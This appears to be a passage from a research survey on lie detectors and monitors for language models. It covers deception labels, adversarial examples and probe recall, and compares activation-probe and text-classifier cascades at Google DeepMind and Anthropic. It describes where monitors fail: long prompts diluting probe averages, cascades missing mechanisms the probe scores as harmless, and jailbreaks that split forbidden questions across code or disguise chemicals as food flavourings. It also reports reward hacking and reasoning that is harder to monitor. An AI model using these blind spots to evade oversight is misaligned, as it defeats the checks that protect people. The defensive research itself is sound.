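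In another test, the prompt told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini then said it was Qwen, although it normally says it is Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had changed what the model believed, so its answer was honest, even though it looks like a lie and at least one existing test uses a similar setup. It was very hard to get Gemini to give up the new identity, unless the prompt had said "*Pretend* you are Qwen". After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity.

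The researchers considered whether Gemini was only following instructions and rejected that explanation because the two prompts had different effects. I don't think the difference rules it out. A model following an instruction to pretend should stop when told to stop pretending, but a model following "You are Qwen" has no pretense to end. Gemini's answer could be an honest mistake or continued obedience, and researchers would have to determine which before using it to test a detector.

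Uncertain labels also affect large datasets. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They checked whether a model's answer under pressure contradicted its answer to a neutral question, then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information. The review changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46% in cases where models might be favoring their own earlier answers.

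The researchers then trained models to report whether they had lied. These detectors worked well on the kinds of lie they were trained on but transferred mainly to situations that looked similar. For example, training on false claims of being unable to do one task helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, while training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The limited transfer could be evidence that lies have different mechanisms, but Hopkins and colleagues offer other explanations. Some of the "lies" may have been reflexes, and some prompts may have changed what the model believed. A model may also be unable to tell why it gave an answer, so a false explanation wouldn't be an attempt to hide anything. If so, the detectors failed to find a common trace of lying partly because some of the examples weren't lies.

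Giving a detector a simpler target helps only in part. Researchers can test whether a model believes its statement is false, whatever its intent. This works best for stable facts that the model states consistently, but even then a prompt can change the belief. Researchers can also label examples as deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, but a detector that does well on these examples may only recognize deception that the model has put into words. EleutherAI notes in a retrospective on a 2026 lie-detection contest that many of the lies tested were factual claims that one could check without understanding the model's goals.

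### Evidence that would favor each side

The best evidence for a common trace would be a detector trained on simple lies that also works, unchanged, on strategic deception about unrelated subjects. In the test cases, the model should deceive less, or differently, when the other person already knows the truth, which would distinguish a bluff from a habit. The tests should also include honest role-play and legitimate secrets, to make sure the detector isn't just recognizing pretense or secrecy. For yes-or-no claims, it should work whether the model falsely says yes or falsely says no. A linear probe that did all this would suggest that the model compares what it says with what it represents as true, although this comparison could be a by-product that the model doesn't use to deceive.

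Removing the signal would test whether the model needs it. If the model stopped deceiving but could still predict people's reactions and keep legitimate secrets, that would strongly support FAR.AI's view. If it kept deceiving in ways that depended on what people knew, that would favor Soares. If deception consists of simpler states, as Angelou and Smith suggest, detectors should be able to find the hidden truth and the model's predictions about the user, but nothing that tracks deception itself from one subject to the next. A failed probe would be weak evidence for this, because a better one might succeed. The evidence would be stronger if flexible probes trained on many kinds of deception also failed, while a detector that combined the separate components worked.

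Smith and colleagues also propose an experiment that doesn't require labeling individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game in which successful lying helps a player win, so each should win about half the time. The researchers then give one player a lie detector. If that player wins more often, the detector provides useful information. But the detector might only have learned a feature of the game, such as which player's role requires lying, so the researchers would have to test it on related games. A detector that helped across many games, with different roles and reasons to lie, would be good evidence of a common trace.

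## Do classifiers reach the same label for different reasons?

Image classifiers often reach the same label for different reasons, as researchers documented before large language models were widely used. Pictures also avoid the main difficulty with labeling deception, because people can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a horse. One 2019 paper found that a classifier relied on several cues for the label "horse", including a copyright tag. Another paper from that year showed that classifiers use fine patterns that people can't see, and used these patterns to explain *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. The main findings of both papers have held up, but adversarial examples reveal less than they seem to about how classifiers label ordinary pictures.

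### Several ways to recognize a horse

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local patterns in each part of a picture and adds them up with fixed weights. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right pictures first, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

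To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels. It works backward from the output. Each unit j passes its relevance R to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = the sum over j of Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (total contribution to j)

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The pixels' relevances add up to the original score and form a heatmap of the picture.

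Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, which produces a graph.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups overlap a little, so look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
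5. Assign the heatmaps to groups with a standard clustering algorithm and inspect examples from each.

Rai and colleagues follow the same idea when they sort prompts by their edge scores. For the Fisher vector classifier, the heatmaps for "horse" formed four groups. One centered on a horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two centered on a copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and nobody had noticed it for almost a decade. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the classifier from recognizing the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the car a horse. Clustering the pictures themselves did not reveal the four groups.

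The count of four groups depends on the method. Two of the groups rely on the same tag, and probably separated only because shrinking the heatmaps puts the tag in different places. The classifier's last step is the same weighted sum for every picture, so, as in the phishing network, one mechanism at the output has several routes into it. A picture with a rider, a hurdle and a tag can activate all of these routes at once. A heatmap shows where the evidence is in a picture, but not how the classifier processes it.

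Psychologists call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Machine learning researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a model relies on a spurious cue, as some of the deception probes did. Test scores don't reveal a shortcut if the test data contain the same cue.

The neural network relied mostly on the horses themselves, perhaps because it had already been trained on a much larger collection. But it used a shortcut for airplanes. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and the padding around airplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

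### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example might be a picture of a dog that a classifier labels "cat" because of changes too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such errors can come from real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had treated them as flaws in the model.

Their definitions use two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

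- A feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is *robust* if the average stays above zero after the worst small change δ to each picture, that is, if the average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) is above zero.

Suppose a small change to a picture can shift any feature by up to 0.3. A feature for ear shape that averages 0.8 still averages 0.5 after the worst change. A feature for fine texture that averages 0.1 falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong class. The texture is useful but *non-robust*. Training for accuracy gives a classifier no reason to avoid it, but *adversarial training*, which trains a model on altered pictures with their correct labels, gives it one.

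To test whether non-robust features are really useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. Take a normal picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Give the picture the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier only on pictures like this, and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

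The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
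| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row's training set, a dog's shape perfectly predicts the label "cat", so a classifier that relied on shape would call normal dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifier must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns, even though visible patterns were also available.

The alterations therefore contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of cats and help to identify them. The first classifier responded to those patterns too, since they changed its answer. So it can label the altered dog a cat using features it also uses on ordinary cats, without a separate mechanism. Only the mix of features is unusual, because the altered dog has a dog's shape with a cat's fine patterns, while an ordinary cat has both the shape and the fine patterns of a cat. The ordinary cat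 is like an email with both cues in the phishing network, and the altered dog is like an email with only cue B.

### What later work confirmed

Later studies support the result of the mislabeled-picture experiment. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to biomedical images.

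A second experiment from 2019 has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. In Crawford and colleagues' version, this classifier was right on 42.2% of pictures with very small alterations, compared with 3.7% for a normal classifier. With somewhat larger alterations, it was right on only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features.

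One reason could be that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only when a model learns from labels.

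### Some adversarial examples are bugs

Other adversarial examples don't seem to use features of the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures in ways that fooled one network but fooled a newly trained network less than 2% of the time. New classifiers trained on these pictures learned almost nothing that worked on normal ones. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features.

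Nakkiran also gave an example with no fine patterns to exploit. The task was to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could still classify the pictures correctly after very large changes to them. But a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels misclassified almost every test picture after a tiny change.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of alteration are. They took altered pictures that had fooled one network and showed them to four others with the same design but different random starting points. If the other networks' outputs changed about as much as they would between real pictures of the two classes, the alteration had probably changed features of the data. If they changed by less than a tenth of that, the alteration had probably exploited a bug in the first network. When each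 pixel could change by at most 1 brightness level out of 255, 64% of the successful alterations were classed as exploiting bugs. The share fell to 40% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8.

A further experiment suggests that these are two separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues trained a network with a method that makes its performance less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The share of bugs at the smallest alteration size fell from 64% to 28%, but the features of the data were as easy to manipulate as before. However, if only one network had learned a feature, their measure would count alterations to it as bugs even if the network used that feature on ordinary pictures.

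### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 perpendicular directions, but a network may need many more features than that. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is the usual meaning of *superposition*. Every active feature then adds a little to the readings of others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the reading for feature j is

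aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

On an ordinary picture, few features are active, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each have a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.05 with "cat", they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat", even if none of them is related to cats.

Gorton and Lewis suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that this could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because they had no way to control its superposition. Pictures altered by a strong attack activated an average of 351 sparse autoencoder features in the last stage,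 compared with 126 for normal pictures. Interference would explain the increase, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also need more features to approximate an unusual activation, whatever its cause.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) made the prediction more precise. For small artificial networks, it calculated from the overlaps between features which alteration should work best. A standard search found alterations very similar to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all classes perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Alterations transferred to other networks 98% of the time when the training data led the networks to arrange their features alike, and 5% of the time when the arrangements varied.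 Similar arrangements of features could therefore explain transfer between networks, which Ilyas and colleagues had attributed to shared non-robust features.

The results for larger networks are mixed. Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer to represent ten classes in two dimensions. The overlaps between classes then predicted how an alteration would affect classes other than its source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. But this network classified only 59% of unaltered pictures correctly, and two dimensions leave little room for any other pattern. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation was 0.16. Strong regularization, which made the network compress its representations by itself, raised the correlation to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary.

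*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tests a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to pack together. This supports the idea that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, but the setup nearly guarantees the result. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacks could make changes several times larger than any weak feature. The network also only had to reproduce its input, so no feature was useful for predicting a label.

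The two explanations differ on how unusual an adversarial example is. If non-robust features are responsible, the altered dog picture contains fine patterns typical of cats. If superposition is responsible, it may contain only many unrelated features whose overlaps add up to "cat". Later layers would process that signal as usual, but it would arrive by a route that contributes almost nothing on ordinary pictures, which is closer to a separate mechanism. The mislabeled-picture experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because Gorton and Lewis can explain it too. They suggest that the alterations combine interfering parts of useful circuits, and that a new classifier can learn from them.

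*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a geometric explanation, attributing adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class. This explanation could be true alongside either of the others, since it describes the shape of the set and not the features that produce it.

### From altered pictures to ordinary ones

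An adversarial example can show that fine patterns are enough to produce a label even when the visible shape suggests a different one, but not how often those patterns decide the label of an ordinary picture. One network might combine shape and fine patterns on every picture (parallel mechanisms), while another might rely on shape for some pictures and on fine patterns for others (mechanistic heterogeneity). The same alterations could fool both networks.

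Unaltered pictures are better evidence. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a normal network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures.

| Which network was right | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Both | 66.1% |
| Only the normal one | 10.0% |
| Only the adversarially trained one | 4.3% |
| Neither | 19.6% |

The researchers conclude that the normal network depended on non-robust features for the 10.0% and that these features caused its errors on the 4.3%. When they blurred away fine detail, the normal network's accuracy on the first group fell from 100% to 24%. A milder blur raised its accuracy on the second group from 0% to 32%. On pictures that both networks had classified correctly, the milder blur reduced accuracy only to 85%.

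These results suggest that the normal network needs fine detail for some ordinary pictures much more than for others. But the way the researchers chose the groups exaggerates the contrast. They sorted pictures by whether the normal network was right, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy in the first group and raise it in the second. Two normal networks would also disagree on some pictures. The normal network may also have relied on fine detail for some of the pictures that both networks got right, so the true share could be higher than 10%.

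Which pictures are affected also depends heavily on the network. The sets of affected pictures for networks with different designs usually had a Jaccard overlap below 0.15. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 affected pictures from the set and added 873 others. Transplanting the fine detail of an affected picture onto another picture transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. So the effect of the fine detail depends on the rest of the picture, unlike that of the copyright tag, which caused the same error on a picture of a car.

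A more direct test would use the same ordinary pictures and remove the fine detail alone, the visible shape alone, and both together, as with units A and B in the phishing network.

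## What does a monitor miss if it knows only some of the mechanisms?

A monitor that knows only some of the mechanisms misses most of the cases that come from the others, but it can still score well on a test if those cases were rare in the test data. How much it misses in real use depends on how common they are there. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published results from internal monitors built for their products, and in these results, how much a single monitor catches varies widely with the kind of input.

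### The recall calculation

*Recall* is the share of bad cases that a monitor catches. If mechanism k produces a fraction pₖ of the bad cases, and the monitor catches a fraction rₖ of those, then

recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here is an invented example with three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Monitor's recall | Share of cases in testing | Share of cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 70% | 20% |
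| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5% | 50% |
| Overall recall | | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The monitor is the same in both columns, and so are the mechanisms. Only the mix has changed.

The test score of 0.79 contains almost no information about mechanism 3, because raising the monitor's recall on it from 0 to 1 would raise the score by only 0.05. An overall recall of R guarantees a recall of at least (R − (1 − p))/p on a mechanism with share p, and guarantees nothing if that number is negative. For a share of 5%, the score must exceed 0.95 to guarantee any recall on the mechanism, and a score of 0.97 guarantees only 0.40. If the test data contain no cases from a mechanism, even a perfect score gives no information about the monitor's recall on it.

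Measuring recall separately for each mechanism would solve this, but it requires labeling each case by mechanism and having enough examples of each. A test set with 200 bad cases would contain about ten from mechanism 3. If the monitor missed all ten, its true recall on that mechanism could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If a mechanism causes 1% of bad cases, a test set with 100 bad cases has a 37% chance of containing none from that mechanism.

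The people running the monitor probably wouldn't notice from the number of alarms that it was catching fewer bad exchanges. If one exchange in 1,000 is bad and the monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 999 false alarms per 100,000 exchanges with either mix. Correct alarms fall from 79 with the test mix to about 37 with the new mix, so the total falls by only 4%.

The mix of mechanisms may also shift toward those the monitor misses more often. In the test data, mechanism 3 accounts for 5% of the cases but 23% of the misses. Someone whose first attempt to misuse a model fails will try something else and then repeat whatever worked. Training a model against a monitor's alarms could shift the mix in the same way.

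The calculation works however the cases are grouped, and published studies mostly group them by type of input, such as short and long prompts. Low recall on one type may come from another mechanism, a spurious cue, or a probe that poorly combines its readings from different tokens, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

### Recall on unfamiliar attacks

Probes for malicious requests often fail on kinds of requests missing from their training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful.

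David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this more systematically with 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contain attacks. Some of the attacks are plainly harmful requests. Others are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which try to replace a model's instructions with an attacker's. The researchers trained a linear probe on all the collections but one, tested it on the one they had left out, and repeated this for each collection. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

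| Collection left out of training | AUC | Recall with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.983 | 78% |
| Jayavibhav (prompt injections) | 0.954 | 34% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 0.917 | 18% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.809 | 24% |
| Deepset (prompt injections) | 0.800 | 6% |
| Mosscap (prompt injections and leaks) | 0.828 | 5% |

Recall averaged 31% over the nine collections with attacks, but that average would be of little use to a company whose users mostly send one kind of attack. A probe like this would catch more than three quarters of attacks that resemble AdvBench, but only one in twenty of those that resemble Mosscap.

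The AUCs look much better than the recalls because recall at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. If 5% of harmless prompts scored above every attack and the rest scored below every attack, the AUC would be 0.95, but a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms would catch no attacks.

Spurious cues may not explain all of this. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on left-out collections than on familiar ones. The dataset-specific shortcuts that Fomin identified with sparse autoencoder features did not account for the gap. It could therefore reflect real differences in how models process the attacks, though it isn't direct evidence of them.

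Monitors that read text can also have low recall at strict thresholds. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to flag high-stakes conversations. According to David and Fomin, the probes caught 43% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, and the best language model reading the text caught about 55%.

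### Why a probe can miss a request in a long prompt

The most detailed public results from a company's own monitors come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google then deployed in Gemini. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new material, including prompts of up to a million tokens in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

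The table gives the percentage of attacks that each classifier missed, followed by its false alarms on two kinds of harmless input.

| Classifier | Missed: short | Missed: long | Missed: several turns | Missed: hidden in a story | False alarms: long, ordinary | False alarms: security talk over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
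| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The first probe misses nearly every long attack. This may be because it scores every token and averages the scores, which is a simpler explanation than Gemini processing harmful requests differently in long prompts. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 and the other 899,900 tokens of the prompt score −1, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request.

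The second probe supports this explanation. Kramár and colleagues trained it in the same way as the first, but when they used it, they replaced the overall average with the highest value of a moving average over recent tokens. It missed 1.7% of long attacks, compared with the first probe's 99.1%. A linear probe trained on shorter inputs could therefore detect the requests in long prompts, and most of the failure came from how the first probe combined its readings.

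Taking the highest value causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because each additional token is another chance for a high score by accident. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The second probe flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. It also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security, so its low miss rate on attacks over several turns is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless conversations.

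An *attention probe* learns which tokens to give more weight. The learned weights alone barely helped with long prompts. Training on long prompts helped more but required 22 times the resources. The researchers got nearly the same result without this training by computing the weighted average over every window of ten tokens and taking the highest average. They used this probe for most of their later experiments.

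We can put these figures into the recall formula with invented shares for each type of attack. If 90% of attacks are short, 5% are long and 5% take several turns, the first probe catches 80% of them and the chosen probe catches 91%. If the three types are equally common, the first probe catches 41% and the chosen probe 87%. The chosen probe's advantage is about 11 percentage points with the first mix and 46 with the second, so a test set made up mostly of short attacks would undervalue that probe.

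The chosen probe still missed 42% of the attacks hidden in stories and a quarter of the attacks that ran over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini might process these attacks through another mechanism, or it might not recognize some of them as attacks. Telling these explanations apart would require a transfer test or an intervention, and the study included neither.

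### One broad probe, several narrow ones or a nonlinear one

The easiest way to cover a missing mechanism is to add examples of it and train one broader probe. This works if a single direction can rank the bad cases from every mechanism above the harmless ones, as it could in the phishing network. One probe can work even when the separate signals point in very different directions. On Google's Gemma-4-12B, David and Fomin found that the average malicious directions from different collections were almost perpendicular (mean cosine similarity 0.18), but a probe trained on all the collections except one had an average AUC of 0.917 on the one left out.

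Rare mechanisms need extra weight in training. If mechanism 3 supplies 5% of the examples, a probe can miss it and still fit the data well. An engineer can weight each mechanism equally, or choose the probe with the best recall on its worst mechanism. A monitor with a recall of 0.70 on all three mechanisms would score below the invented monitor's 0.79 in testing, but it would still catch 70% of cases after the mix of mechanisms changed.

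Several specialized probes make more sense when no single direction works well everywhere, as in Natarajan and colleagues' deception tests. But an engineer who doesn't know in advance which kind of case will arrive has to run all the probes, and their false alarms add up. With five independent probes that each flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049

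On a million harmless exchanges, that is 49,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each probe's false-alarm rate has to drop to about 0.2%, which makes it catch fewer real cases. The combined rate is lower if the probes tend to flag the same harmless exchanges, and it can't exceed 5% even if they never overlap. Sending each input to only one probe avoids the problem, but this works only for differences visible beforehand, such as the length of a prompt. Five specialized probes still cover only the five mechanisms someone had examples of.

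A *nonlinear probe* helps when the mechanisms leave signals that a linear probe can't combine into one score. Suppose one mechanism moves an activation to +1, another moves it to −1, and harmless inputs leave it at 0. No linear probe that reads only this activation can score both mechanisms above the harmless inputs, but a probe that squares the activation can.

On real data, this flexibility has not often helped. A quadratic probe did no better than a linear one on the lies in Moustafa and colleagues' data. In David and Fomin's main comparison of probes that read all the tokens, the attention and MLP probes scored between 0.1 AUC points lower and 2.7 points higher than a probe that simply averages over the tokens. The performance of nonlinear probes also depends more on the random starting point of training. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 starting points and kept the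 version with the best validation score. This helped much less than choosing a better design, which suggests that engineers should try other ways of combining tokens before repeating training many times.

### Where in the computation to read

A probe placed after different mechanisms merge can detect all of them, as in the phishing network. The shared refusal signal is the best candidate so far for such a merging point. But a monitor for harmful requests can't rely on that signal, because the most important requests to catch are the ones the model is about to answer. The monitor has to read the model after different kinds of harm have merged into a common signal but before the decision to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal makes this plausible, although they also found that harmfulness directions vary with the category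 of harm.

An engineer can also create a common place to read, as David and Fomin did:

1. Let the model process the user's message as usual.
2. Add a short instruction that tells the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign.
3. Read the activations at the last token of this instruction, before the model answers it.
4. Discard the instruction, so that the reply to the user is the same as it would have been without it.

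The main instruction is only 29 tokens long, so it adds little computation. On Gemma, it raised the average cosine similarity between the malicious directions from 0.18 to about 0.90. With the instruction, a direction averaged from all the other collections separated a new collection from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.93, up from 0.74.

Almost any added text had much the same effect on this AUC as the instruction, even a remark that the ocean covers most of the planet. The effect therefore doesn't show that the instruction makes the model run every kind of attack through one classification mechanism. Much of the benefit may come from reading every prompt at the same words, where differences in how the prompts end matter less. On Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the AUC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without any added text.

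The instruction's wording affected recall more than AUC. At a 1% false alarm rate, the instruction to classify inputs as malicious or benign raised average recall on left-out collections from 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma, but by only 4.5 points on Qwen. An instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved AUC about as much on Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Llama's recall by 8 points. On Gemma, the best instruction raised the AUC for Mosscap from 0.832 to 0.916, but the probe still caught only 3.8% of those attacks.

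A monitor can also read every layer at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear probe on the activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Claude, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this probe, and probes on fewer layers always did worse. Developers can train such a probe without knowing where the mechanisms merge, and it can pick up signals that never merge.

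An all-layer probe also takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Adding a monitor that reads the text

A second monitor is most useful if it misses different cases from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two language models they had trained to classify the text of an exchange. The two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of the better text classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the better text classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. However, the researchers tuned the weights for averaging on the test data, which makes every combination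 look somewhat better than it should.

How the two monitors are connected matters a great deal for unfamiliar mechanisms. Suppose a probe catches 5% of the cases from mechanism 3, and a text monitor catches 60% of them. If both read everything, either can raise the alarm, and their misses are independent, the combined recall is

1 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.62

This is expensive, because a language model has to read every exchange. Companies therefore prefer a *cascade*, in which the probe checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the text monitor. If the probe sends just the 5% that it would have flagged on its own, the cascade's recall is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The cascade's recall on any mechanism can't exceed the probe's, because the text monitor sees only what the probe sends it.

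The usual remedy is to have the probe send a second classifier far more exchanges than the probe would flag by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' final system did this in a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the text classifier's at 0.45, and flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the text classifier read. It still used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier system in which a text classifier read everything.

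People Anthropic asked to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The rate of serious weaknesses, 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, is the lowest of the systems Anthropic tested. The previous cascade had five in 569,000 attempts, or 0.009 per 1,000, but the counts are so small that the difference could easily be luck.

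In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe decides the cases it scores very high or very low, and only the uncertain cases in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone. A version that used Flash less often still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons is large. This design is vulnerable to a mechanism that the probe confidently scores as harmless. Also sending Flash a small random sample of the low-scoring exchanges would help reveal such a mechanism. If one exchange in 1,000 were bad and the probe missed most of them, a sample of 10,000 would contain up to about ten bad exchanges.

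Text monitors also miss some attacks. Anthropic's older system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavorings. In such exchanges, the input and the output can each look harmless when read separately. With a single classifier that reads both together, the rate of serious weaknesses fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000.

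The text may also become less informative for monitors of a model's own behavior. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A text monitor's recall can therefore fall from one model to the next, even if the newer model misbehaves in the same ways.

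### Translating activations into text

Most of the evidence above concerns harmful requests from users, for which engineers can collect examples. It is harder to list in advance the ways a model might misbehave on its own. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats on a task to earn its reward, and probes that detect this signal. But like any other probe, one trained on known ways of cheating could have much lower recall on a new one.

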